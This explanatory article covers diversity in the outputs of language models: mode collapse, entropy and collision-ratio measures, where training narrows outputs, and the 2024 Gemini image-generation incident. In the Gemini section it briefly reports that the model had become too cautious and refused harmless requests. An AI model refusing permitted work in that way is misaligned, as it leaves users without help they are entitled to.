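# When to require diversity in the behaviour of AI models, and what it costs

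## Diversity constraints and the training they act on

A diversity constraint is any term, rule or procedure in the training of an AI model, or in a search for solutions, that requires the model's outputs or internal parts to be varied, to cover a broad range or to be used evenly. Developers add such constraints because the training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant tends to make its answers more alike. Some of that sameness is welcome, because a model that no longer makes mistakes gives fewer different answers. The rest is a loss to users who want several different ideas.

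### Output distributions and entropy

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each prompt therefore determines one probability distribution over all possible answers, called the output distribution.

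For most prompts nobody can write that distribution down, because there are too many possible answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed it exactly for a request with few answers, a random integer between 1 and 30. For each integer he multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops there, because otherwise the probability of "1" would include answers such as "17" that begin with it. Google's Gemma 3, a small model with four billion parameters, started with a nearly even distribution, in which the most likely number, 5, had a probability of 6%. After Google trained it to follow instructions, 17 had a probability of more than 99.9%.

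A single 17 from the trained version looks like any other random pick, and the earlier version also gives 17 about 3% of the time. Diversity in this sense is a property of a set of samples, so only many requests, or a calculation like Ansari's, can show that the trained version almost never gives anything else. Practitioners in the study *Beyond One Output* (2026) had met this problem in their work. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times, and another complained that any single output from one model could equally have come from its rival.

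The usual measure of how far a distribution spreads is entropy. With base-2 logarithms it comes in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. In between lies GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked it 200 times for a fair coin flip and got heads 85% of the time, which works out at 0.61 bits. Thirty equally likely numbers would have 4.91 bits. On Ansari's figures, instruction training took the small Gemma model from about 4.83 bits to less than 0.01.

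Longer answers need to be grouped before their entropy means much, or twenty rewordings of one joke would count as twenty jokes. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how stored memories affect the variety of a model's replies, uses a second language model to group replies that serve the same function, then computes entropy over these classes. With two classes, ten replies have an entropy of 1 bit if they split five and five, but 0.47 bits if they split nine and one.

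### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, with a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If half of all texts continue a phrase one way and half another, the loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation half the probability. Pretraining therefore rewards matching the distribution of human text, including the bad text. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

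Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to example answers, so it rewards imitating them. The diversity of the model's outputs should then depend on the diversity of the examples. Consistent with this, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that SFT reduced diversity more when the examples came from two teacher models than when they came from many sources.

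Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the judges' choice, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Both methods favour the kind of answer a judge would pick.

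In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers instead of a judge. For example, if the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, its reward is 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, makes the correct ones more likely, and then repeats the process on the same questions.

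These rewards score one answer at a time. An answer earns nothing extra for differing from the others, so the reward does nothing to preserve a second good answer, and a later section gives a proof that optimising such a reward narrows the outputs. The reward stages are only part of the cause, however. Jang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose public description mentions SFT but no RLHF, was also worse than its base model at drawing from a stated distribution.

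Reinforcement learning can push a model a long way from where it started, and developers commonly hold it back with a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. The penalty is a cost on how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. With the penalty included, training maximises the average, over answers y that the model itself produces, of

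r(y) − β log [p(y) / q(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward, p(y) is the probability the model in training gives the answer, q(y) is the probability the reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. If the reference model outputs heads and tails equally often, a trained model that outputs heads 85% of the time has a divergence of 0.39 bits from it, and one that always outputs heads has a divergence of 1 bit.

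The penalty has some obvious weaknesses as a way to preserve diversity. Lambert points out that it is largest where the trained model favours answers to which the reference model gave a low probability. It is much smaller when the trained model drops an answer altogether, so it prevents strange text better than it preserves rare good answers. The reference model may also have already lost diversity during SFT. And many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have removed the penalty so that the model can explore more freely. Lambert's examples include Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1.

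### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates on a few outputs although many others would be as good. (In statistics, the mode is the most frequent value.) In an experiment from *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times and collected 1,008 jokes. Of these, 348 were distinct texts, or 128 after opening phrases and stray formatting were removed. When the researchers grouped retellings of the same pun, 25 jokes accounted for 917 of the 1,008.

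Later models also overuse particular outputs. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) is named after a solitary lighthouse keeper who recurs in stories written by language models. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls, which suggests that banning the most common answer mostly shifts the model to the next most common one.

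Collapse is easy to miss during development because the collapsed outputs are often good. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a typical case in which the reward goes up, the KL divergence settles, and each answer scores well on whatever the developers measure. The undated essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that casual users can miss it too, because training improves the first answer they see, while the loss of diversity shows only across many outputs.

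A model can retain the alternatives even when its output has collapsed. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) draws on about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The poems were often repetitive for common forms and subjects, but for rare or unusual requests their variety approached that of human poets. Jang and colleagues found the same gap in a simpler task. When told to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, although it gave the probabilities as 0.70 and 0.30 when asked in a single call to describe the distribution.

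### The forms of a constraint and the places where it acts

The most direct way to counter a loss of diversity is to add a penalty or bonus to the training objective. An entropy bonus, for example, rewards the model for spreading probability over more outputs, whatever their quality. The KL penalty can have a similar effect when the reference model is more varied than the model being trained. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists strong KL penalties among the common remedies, but argues that collapse persists despite careful tuning because the objective itself causes it.

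On that view the objective has to change, and the paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 80% of the time and another, equally correct, 20% of the time. Ordinary training reinforces the first answer four times as often because it comes up four times as often. With the proposed scaling, the second answer earns four times the reward each time it appears, so the two receive equal reinforcement overall.

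Search procedures can enforce variety with an archive. The search sorts candidates into bins by chosen features, such as a joke's subject and length, and keeps the best candidate in each bin. A short joke about cats then competes only with other short jokes about cats, so a better joke about computers cannot replace it. Other constraints are rules about the content of a single answer, such as requiring a reply on a disputed question to set out several of the positions people hold. Developers can put such a rule in the model's standing instructions or train the model on it.

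These constraints also act in different places. An entropy bonus acts across samples, on the answers many people get when they ask the same thing. A rule about several positions acts within one answer. A model that gives everyone the same essay with the same five views has breadth within the answer but no entropy across samples. GPT-4o matched a target distribution much better within one answer than across samples. When Jang and colleagues asked it for one draw per call, the pooled draws missed the target by 0.52 on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible. When they asked for a list of draws in one call, the error was 0.03.

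A diversity constraint can also act inside the network. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. If the router sends nearly every token to the same few experts, the rest are barely used, so developers add a rule that favours spreading tokens evenly. This does not necessarily make the model's text more varied.

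The difficulty with all of these is that variety is separate from quality. When a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, an entropy bonus can only move probability from the correct answer, 77, to wrong ones. When it is asked for a joke, the same bonus might bring back a hundred good jokes or a hundred bad ones, and the entropy could be the same either way. So the question for any diversity constraint is whether it adds good alternatives or errors.

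Whether training appears to reduce diversity depends on which outputs a study counts. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) compares several studies of this effect. Among them, Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models produced more variety in meaning than base models when only valid programs counted, mainly because more of their programs were valid. Sorensen and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models covered fewer of the valid answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity over all outputs and then over only the correct ones, which separated the loss of incorrect outputs from narrowing among correct ones. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the lost diversity. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, it made up 38%, so a constraint that simply restored the base model's diversity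 there would bring back more variety in broken programs than in working ones.

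## Deciding whether outputs should vary, and by how much

Some of a base model's diversity consists of mistakes, so a developer needs a different standard. This is the target distribution, the spread of outputs that the task calls for. Depending on the task, the target may be a single answer, a broad range of answers, or a range that is broad in one respect and narrow in another.

### Four contexts and a question about pain

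In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Harnoor Dhingra judges variation by whether it serves the purpose of the task, and distinguishes four contexts. In the factual context, the aim is to be correct, so variation in what the model asserts usually means error (the "madness" of the title). In the interactional context, the aim is to be useful and interesting to the user, which calls for variety in creative writing and brainstorming ("magic"). In the societal context, the aim is fair representation, and a model fails if it keeps returning to the same kind of person or culture ("sin"). In the safety context, the model should keep to its limits however a user phrases a request, so consistency is desirable ("heaven").

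The labels describe what usually holds, and Dhingra gives exceptions. Two programs can differ in their code as long as they produce the same result. In conversation, different users should get different replies, but each user expects the model to stay consistent with what they have already told it. Some factual questions have more than one right answer. The President of the United States in 2025 was Joe Biden until 20 January and Donald Trump afterwards, so a reply with only one name is incomplete.

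Dhingra's worked example is the question "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?", to which three of the contexts apply at once. The model's claims about drugs and their interactions should always agree with the medical evidence. The model should never suggest a dangerous dose, and it should cover a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. These requirements are compatible because the model can offer a broad list of treatments while keeping the facts about each one the same.

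Each answer also has to include the range of treatments. If a model recommended only physiotherapy to one patient and only medication to the next, its answers would be diverse across samples, but each patient would still see only one option. An entropy bonus would be a bad way to get this range, because it rewards variation in a drug's dose as much as in the choice of drug.

Other conflicts remain even when the answer is divided into parts. Leaving age and race out of medical material can avoid stereotypes, but it can also make diagnosis less accurate, because both are often clinically relevant. Reward models built for safety can penalise African American English and so push a model towards one way of writing. The framework helps identify such conflicts, but Dhingra acknowledges that it has no rule for resolving them.

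### Choosing what should vary

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) turns a similar idea into instructions that a model can follow. It divides tasks into eight types and specifies what counts as a meaningful difference between two responses for each type. Responses to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should not differ, while responses to "Name one Spanish-speaking country" should name different countries. Responses to "How many divisors does 196 have?" can use different methods, but the answer is always nine. Riddles should differ in their creative elements, and advice should differ in its point of view.

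General requests for diversity don't account for these distinctions. In tests that sampled five responses to each question with one right answer, general diversity prompts produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. Prompts written for the type of task kept GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to a single answer. On maths problems, these specific prompts produced two or three different methods, which the general prompts failed to do. This approach depends on the model recognising the type of task, which the commercial models did about 85% of the time and two small open-weight models did about half the time.

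The definitions also seem to match what people care about. Eleven people judged 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses using the definitions, and eleven others judged the same pairs by their own sense of what a user would find meaningfully different. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. The study was small and left out maths problems.

Someone still has to decide which differences matter, and Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, wants the people a system affects to have a say. On this account, diversity has no meaning until they specify a context and a set of "structures", which are features of a text, each scored from 0 to 1. The average scores over many outputs show the model's default.

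In a case study, Rios-Sialer collected 201 short love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small older model from Anthropic. Three other models judged whether the nurse was male or female and whether the couple was of different sexes or the same sex. The average score was 0.73 for a female nurse and 0.02 for a male one, and no story had a same-sex couple. When Rios-Sialer made the story begin "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the scores rose to 0.87 for a male nurse and 0.20 for a same-sex couple. A count of distinct plots or words could have missed both the default to female nurses and different-sex couples and the association between male nurses and same-sex couples.

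Rios-Sialer and Dhingra agree that sameness can be good. Rios-Sialer gives the example of toxicity, which developers rightly try to eliminate from every output. But Dhingra derives the standard for when sameness is good from the objective of the task, while Rios-Sialer leaves it to stakeholders and admits that who should count as a stakeholder is an open question.

How well a model scores depends on the standard chosen. Rios-Sialer's measure of balance is the entropy of the average scores after scaling them to add up to 1, so it is highest when every structure has the same average score. Suppose that nine in ten nurses in some country are women. A model that writes female nurses in nine stories out of ten matches that population, but a model that writes equal numbers of male and female nurses gets a higher balance score. Either could be a reasonable target for fiction, but a simulation of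 the country's hospitals would need to match the population.

### The collision ratio

Once there is a target, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, offer a simple way to check whether a model varies as much as it should. They imagine drawing two answers independently for the same prompt. The collision probability is the chance that the two are the same:

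C = Σ p²

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. The collision ratio compares the model with the target:

R = C(model) / C(target)

If R is 1, the model repeats itself as often as the target distribution does, so its diversity is calibrated. If R is above 1, the model repeats itself too often (mode collapse), and if R is below 1, it varies more than the target (over-dispersion). The effective number of options is 1/C. For example, four equally likely answers have a C of 0.25, so 1/C is 4.

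Suppose 50% of people answer a survey question with "agree", 30% with "neutral" and 20% with "disagree". The probability that two randomly chosen people give the same answer is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Three imaginary models compare with these people as follows.

| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | C | Effective options | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (target) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 | 1 |
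| Model that favours "agree" | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.665 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Model that picks evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.333 | 3.0 | 0.88 |
| Model with the order reversed | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.38 | 2.6 | 1 |

The model that picks evenly has the highest possible entropy, but its answers don't match the population's. The reversed model's answers don't match either, yet its ratio is perfect because R measures only how much the answers vary. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's coin flips, which landed heads 85% of the time, have an R of 1.49.

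### Models on both sides of the target

Skobelev and colleagues tested four open-weight models with two to four billion parameters on questions from the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the international World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked how one of its members would answer. They recorded the model's probability for each option, calculated how often two answers drawn from those probabilities would match, and compared this with how often the answers of two real respondents from that group matched.

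Three of the four models had collapsed. Their median ratios ranged from 1.61 to 2.92, so they had between about a third and two-thirds as many effective options as people. Each did worst on the World Values Survey. The fourth model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10.

Qwen3.5-2B's distribution of answers was nevertheless far from the human one. The researchers also measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions match. Before fine-tuning, the median distance was at least 0.318 for every model on every survey, so even the best-calibrated model typically misplaced about a third of its probability.

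Supervised fine-tuning on real survey responses improved both measures. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys, and with the full data the median distance fell to between 0.06 and 0.11. But small amounts of data could make a model worse. Early in fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22, so stopping there would have introduced a collapse that the original model did not have.

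For code, the researchers used the same four models and a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Two complete programs almost never match exactly, so they used a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead of exact collisions. The score compares program structure and ignores comments, formatting and variable names. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were over-dispersed, and both of Google's Gemma models had collapsed. Fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved all four models' ratios towards 1. The human programs all worked, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been wrong solutions.

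There is a mathematical reason to expect movement from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target, model)

where KL is the divergence of the model from the target, in natural logarithms. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is this divergence plus a constant that training cannot change. As the model learns the target distribution, the gap in collisions therefore has to close, whichever side it started on. A divergence of 0.01, for instance, allows a gap of at most 0.1. The bound is of little use for long outputs such as programs, because the divergence adds up over every token. And it does not promise that preference training will reach the human distribution, because the answers that earn the most reward may be distributed differently, however much data there is.

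### Varying because the goal is uncertain

Often nobody has thousands of samples from the target. A different argument starts from uncertainty about what the user wants. If the reward is a single known function and the model gets one try, it can always do as well as possible by giving one best answer every time. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, show how this changes when the reward is unknown and the model can try again. (MaxEnt RL is reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus.)

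Suppose a cookie is hidden in one of two jars, with an 80% chance that it is in the left one. A person who always looks in the left jar will never find a cookie in the right one. If the person chooses at random with the same probabilities on every try, the search takes the fewest tries on average when the probability of choosing each jar is proportional to the square root of the chance that it holds the cookie. Here that means looking left two-thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 tries on average, compared with 2 for looking left 80% of the time.

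A person who remembers the first jar, though, can look left and then right, and needs only 1.2 tries on average. Randomness helps the other searcher because they have no memory of where they looked. A language model likewise can't see its earlier answer when a user asks the same thing again in a new chat. Within one chat, it can see its first answer and deliberately give a different one.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, train models to give varied answers by changing the reward in two ways. They replace the single reward with several possible rewards, each with a probability, and they draw a set of n answers from the model and count only the best one under each possible reward. Both changes are needed to favour variety. With one known reward, a model that always gives the same answer can still get the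 highest score, even when only the best of n answers counts.

Their result also specifies how much to vary. Suppose a user asks for a birthday toast, and there is an 80% chance that they want a funny one and a 20% chance that they want a sincere one. For two options like these, the general formula reduces to

p₁ / p₂ = (a₁ / a₂)^(1/(n−1))

where p₁ and p₂ are how often the model should give each kind of toast and a₁ and a₂ are the chances that the user wants it. With two tries the model should be funny 80% of the time. With five tries the figure falls to 59%, and with more it approaches an even split. At five tries the user has a 98% chance of getting the right kind of toast at least once, compared with 80% if every toast is funny.

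The argument does not apply when each person sees only one answer. If 80% of users want a funny toast, a model that is always funny satisfies 80% of them. A model that is funny at random 80% of the time satisfies only 68%, because it gives some people who want jokes a sincere toast. Differences in what users want therefore do not by themselves justify varying the answer at random. The model could ask which kind of toast the user wants, or write one of each in the same reply.

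Someone or something must also be able to recognise the best answer. A user can choose between two drafts of a toast but not between two guesses at a date they don't know, and a model that doesn't know the date should say so. In training, a group of judges can do some of the checking. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on maths problems with eight judges, of whom six, three or one had the right answer, without telling the model which. Their method coped better with the wrong judges than standard training did. So keeping several candidates during training can help even when the finished model should give one answer.

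In a simpler test, one reward favoured number sequences that were all odd or all even, whichever matched the prompt, and another favoured the opposite. Under standard training the two rewards cancelled out and the model learned nothing, while the new method produced both kinds of sequence. In each experiment, however, the researchers supplied the set of possible rewards. For a real task the developer has to supply it, which again means deciding which differences matter.

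### One rule for every picture: Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app shows what can happen when a constraint has no conditions. Google launched the app's image generator in February 2024. On 20 February, a user posted the pictures it made for the prompt "generate an image of a 1943 German soldier". According to AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024), they showed Nazi-era troops from diverse ethnic backgrounds. On 22 February, Google stopped the app from making images of people.

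The next day a senior vice president gave Google's account of the cause (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as historical settings and prompts that specified a person's race, like "a Black teacher in a classroom". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

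Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that Gemini rewrote users' prompts to make the results more diverse, and that ChatGPT had done the same with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. If so, the app imposed the constraint by adding an instruction to the user's request. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the offence and bias were "completely unacceptable". Google began to restore image generation of people in August 2024 with a newer image model, and its *New in Gemini* mentions improved test sets and clear product principles among the changes.

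How much the people in pictures of dog walkers should vary is a matter of choice, and showing a range of people is reasonable. Pictures of German soldiers in 1943 should vary only within the narrow range that is historically accurate. A rule that tells the model to show a range of people can therefore correct a collapse in pictures of dog walkers but cause over-dispersion in pictures of the soldiers, so tests on dog walkers alone would not have revealed the fault.

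*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in other image generators. The researchers asked for pictures of participants in historical events and used software to classify the faces into seven racial groups. DALL-E 3's accuracy about which groups had been present fell from 65% to 57% when they added a phrase asking for diverse racial groups. The images showed about 1.3 groups too many on average without the phrase, and 2.0 with it.

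When a language model first looked up the event on Wikipedia and added what it found to the prompt, accuracy rose to 69%, higher than with no request for diversity, and the excess fell to about 1.0. The lookup helped because it gave the image generator a target before the request for diversity. The face classifier and the historical labels, most of which came from another language model, are imperfect, but the same tools scored every version.

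### A target for each kind of request

The table below gives a starting point for five common situations. A request such as the one about chronic pain combines several of them, so a different row applies to each part of the answer.

| Situation | Example | What may vary | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | The number of divisors of 196 | Wording and method | The right answer every time, or an admission that the model does not know |
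| Many right answers | A riddle or a birthday toast | The answer itself, among good ones | Wide coverage of good answers, with more spread if the user can try several times |
| A known distribution | A coin flip or a simulated survey | The answer, in fixed proportions | The right proportions, which also bring R close to 1 |
| A contested question | Whether voting should be compulsory | The positions, but not the facts | The main positions people hold, either within each answer or in proportion across answers |
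| A firm rule | A request for a dangerous dose | Wording and tone | The same decision however the user phrases the request |

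## Measuring how much diversity was lost, and whether it was worth having

After choosing a target, a developer must measure how far training has moved the model away from it. For coin flips, this only requires counting heads and tails. Two stories almost never match word for word, so for longer outputs researchers have to score how similar they are, and different scoring methods can give opposite results for the same set of answers.

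### Four ways to score a set of answers

Karouzos and colleagues used four measures, each of which turns several answers to one prompt into a single number. The simplest counts the distinct sequences of one to five neighbouring tokens, then divides that count by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce, so that long answers don't score differently merely because they are long. This measure does not account for paraphrase. "The ship sank in a storm" and "Heavy winds sent our vessel down" share no words, so they count as entirely different.

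Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers that defines a direction in space, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The diversity score is the average of 1 minus the cosine over all pairs of answers, so it is 0 when all the answers have the same direction. This measure handles paraphrase much better, but topic, style and content all affect the same score, and two answers to one prompt nearly always share a topic.

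A third measure looks for logical contradiction. A classifier reads two answers and estimates the probability that one implies the other and the probability that it contradicts it. The score for the pair is

1 − [P(implies) − P(contradicts)]

averaged over both directions. It is near 0 when each answer implies the other, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when they mostly conflict. A high score can come from a range of opinions or from a range of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped a reasoning model from writing out its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 while its accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. The embedding distance hardly changed. They concluded that the model was producing more varied wrong answers.

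The Vendi score turns the embeddings into an effective number of different answers. It starts from a table of the cosines between all pairs of K answers, divided by K. The eigenvalues of that table, written λ, are K numbers that add up to 1 and show how much of the set lies along each independent direction. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

which is the entropy formula with eigenvalues in place of probabilities, converted from an entropy to a number of options. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated answers score 16. Now suppose that eight answers are copies of one text and eight are copies of another. If the two texts have a cosine of 0, the score is 2. If their cosine is 0.7, the only eigenvalues above zero are 0.85 and 0.15, and the score is about 1.5. The result is easier to interpret than an average distance, but it repeats any error in the embeddings, so agreement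 between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

### The early dispute about RLHF

The debate about which stage of training narrows a model's outputs goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version that followed instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer, and often put more than 99% probability on a single next token. In several trials janus changed a sentence in the middle of the reply, and the model still returned to nearly the same ending.

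Training changed the model in ways that lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, would not. If training had only had the effect of a lower temperature, raising the temperature should have brought the variety back. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense before they departed from the template. Training also changed which numbers the model chose most often, which a change of temperature cannot do.

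The post wrongly blamed RLHF. Janus added a correction after several people said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from early 2023, explained that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The reply also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found no fixation on 97. Across several prompts, neither the base model nor the tuned models consistently had the highest entropy. The reply argued that RLHF might be safer than ordinary fine-tuning, which usually lacks the KL penalty that limits how much entropy a model can lose.

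These tests measured the entropy of the next token, and a commenter objected that this could miss a loss of diversity. In one known case, an RLHF model steered every story towards a wedding party. Such a model may still have many ways to word each sentence, so its entropy at each token may be normal even though all its stories end the same way. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings of whole texts. Someone replied that they had already tried this and given up because the embeddings put similar texts far apart.

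Comparing training stages within one model gave firmer evidence. Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a model with seven billion parameters to summarise text, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second step reduced both the variety of word sequences and the embedding distance between summaries. Karouzos and colleagues add that the summaries of different texts became more alike. So RLHF left the outputs less diverse than they were after SFT. But because the comparison starts after SFT, it doesn't measure how much diversity SFT itself had removed.

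### Similarity between models

A user whose chatbot repeats itself can try another one, but this helps only if the models give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

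Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, which had cosines between 0.1 and 0.2. They add in a later version of their paper that this range only indicates the scale and is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison by pairing answers from Jiang and colleagues' collection that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief.

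The median cosine similarity of the pairs with different ideas was between 0.70 and 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The evidence for similarity between models is weaker than the evidence for repetition within one, because the lower end of the range for different models, 0.71, is no higher than the typical value for different ideas.

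The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers seemed to form two groups, one around a river and the other around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, and found that the answers were indeed concentrated, but around one dominant metaphor, with many rare ones. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving.

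Nobody knows how many people would also choose a river, which is among the oldest metaphors for time. Without that figure, we cannot calculate a collision ratio or tell whether the models have collapsed or learned a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to collect human answers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the systems that score answers can recognise more than one good answer. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models and language models acting as judges matched the average human rating less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. A reward model may therefore score one answer above another that people like just as much, and training on those scores then favours the first.

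### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

The most detailed account of where diversity disappears comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who studied Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage of training. The researchers used 13 checkpoints with seven billion parameters each. One was the base model, and the others belonged to three lines of training that all started from it:

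- Think (three checkpoints) learns to reason at length before it answers, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct (three checkpoints) answers directly, and goes through the same three stages with different data.
- RL-Zero (six checkpoints) skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model, with a different reward or length of training for each version.

The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and contested questions. Each task usually had 500 prompts. The researchers drew 16 samples per prompt and compared the final answers, excluding the written reasoning. The table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance each stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks.

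| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same methods in the same order, but nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened during SFT, while a large part of Instruct's happened during DPO. The researchers attribute this difference to the SFT examples, which for Think came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT and was then trained on examples from a wider range of models. This second round of SFT recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so SFT can increase diversity as well as reduce it.

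The broader examples probably explain the recovery, but this is not proven, because the Instruct data also left out written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. DPO then removed much of the recovered diversity, and the two lines finished at about the same level. A developer who broadens the SFT data and then runs the usual preference training may therefore gain little diversity.

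RL-Zero kept far more diversity but was a much weaker assistant. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The amount of diversity kept also depended on the kind of reward. The version trained to follow instructions that a program can check kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while the version trained to write code that passes tests kept 88%.

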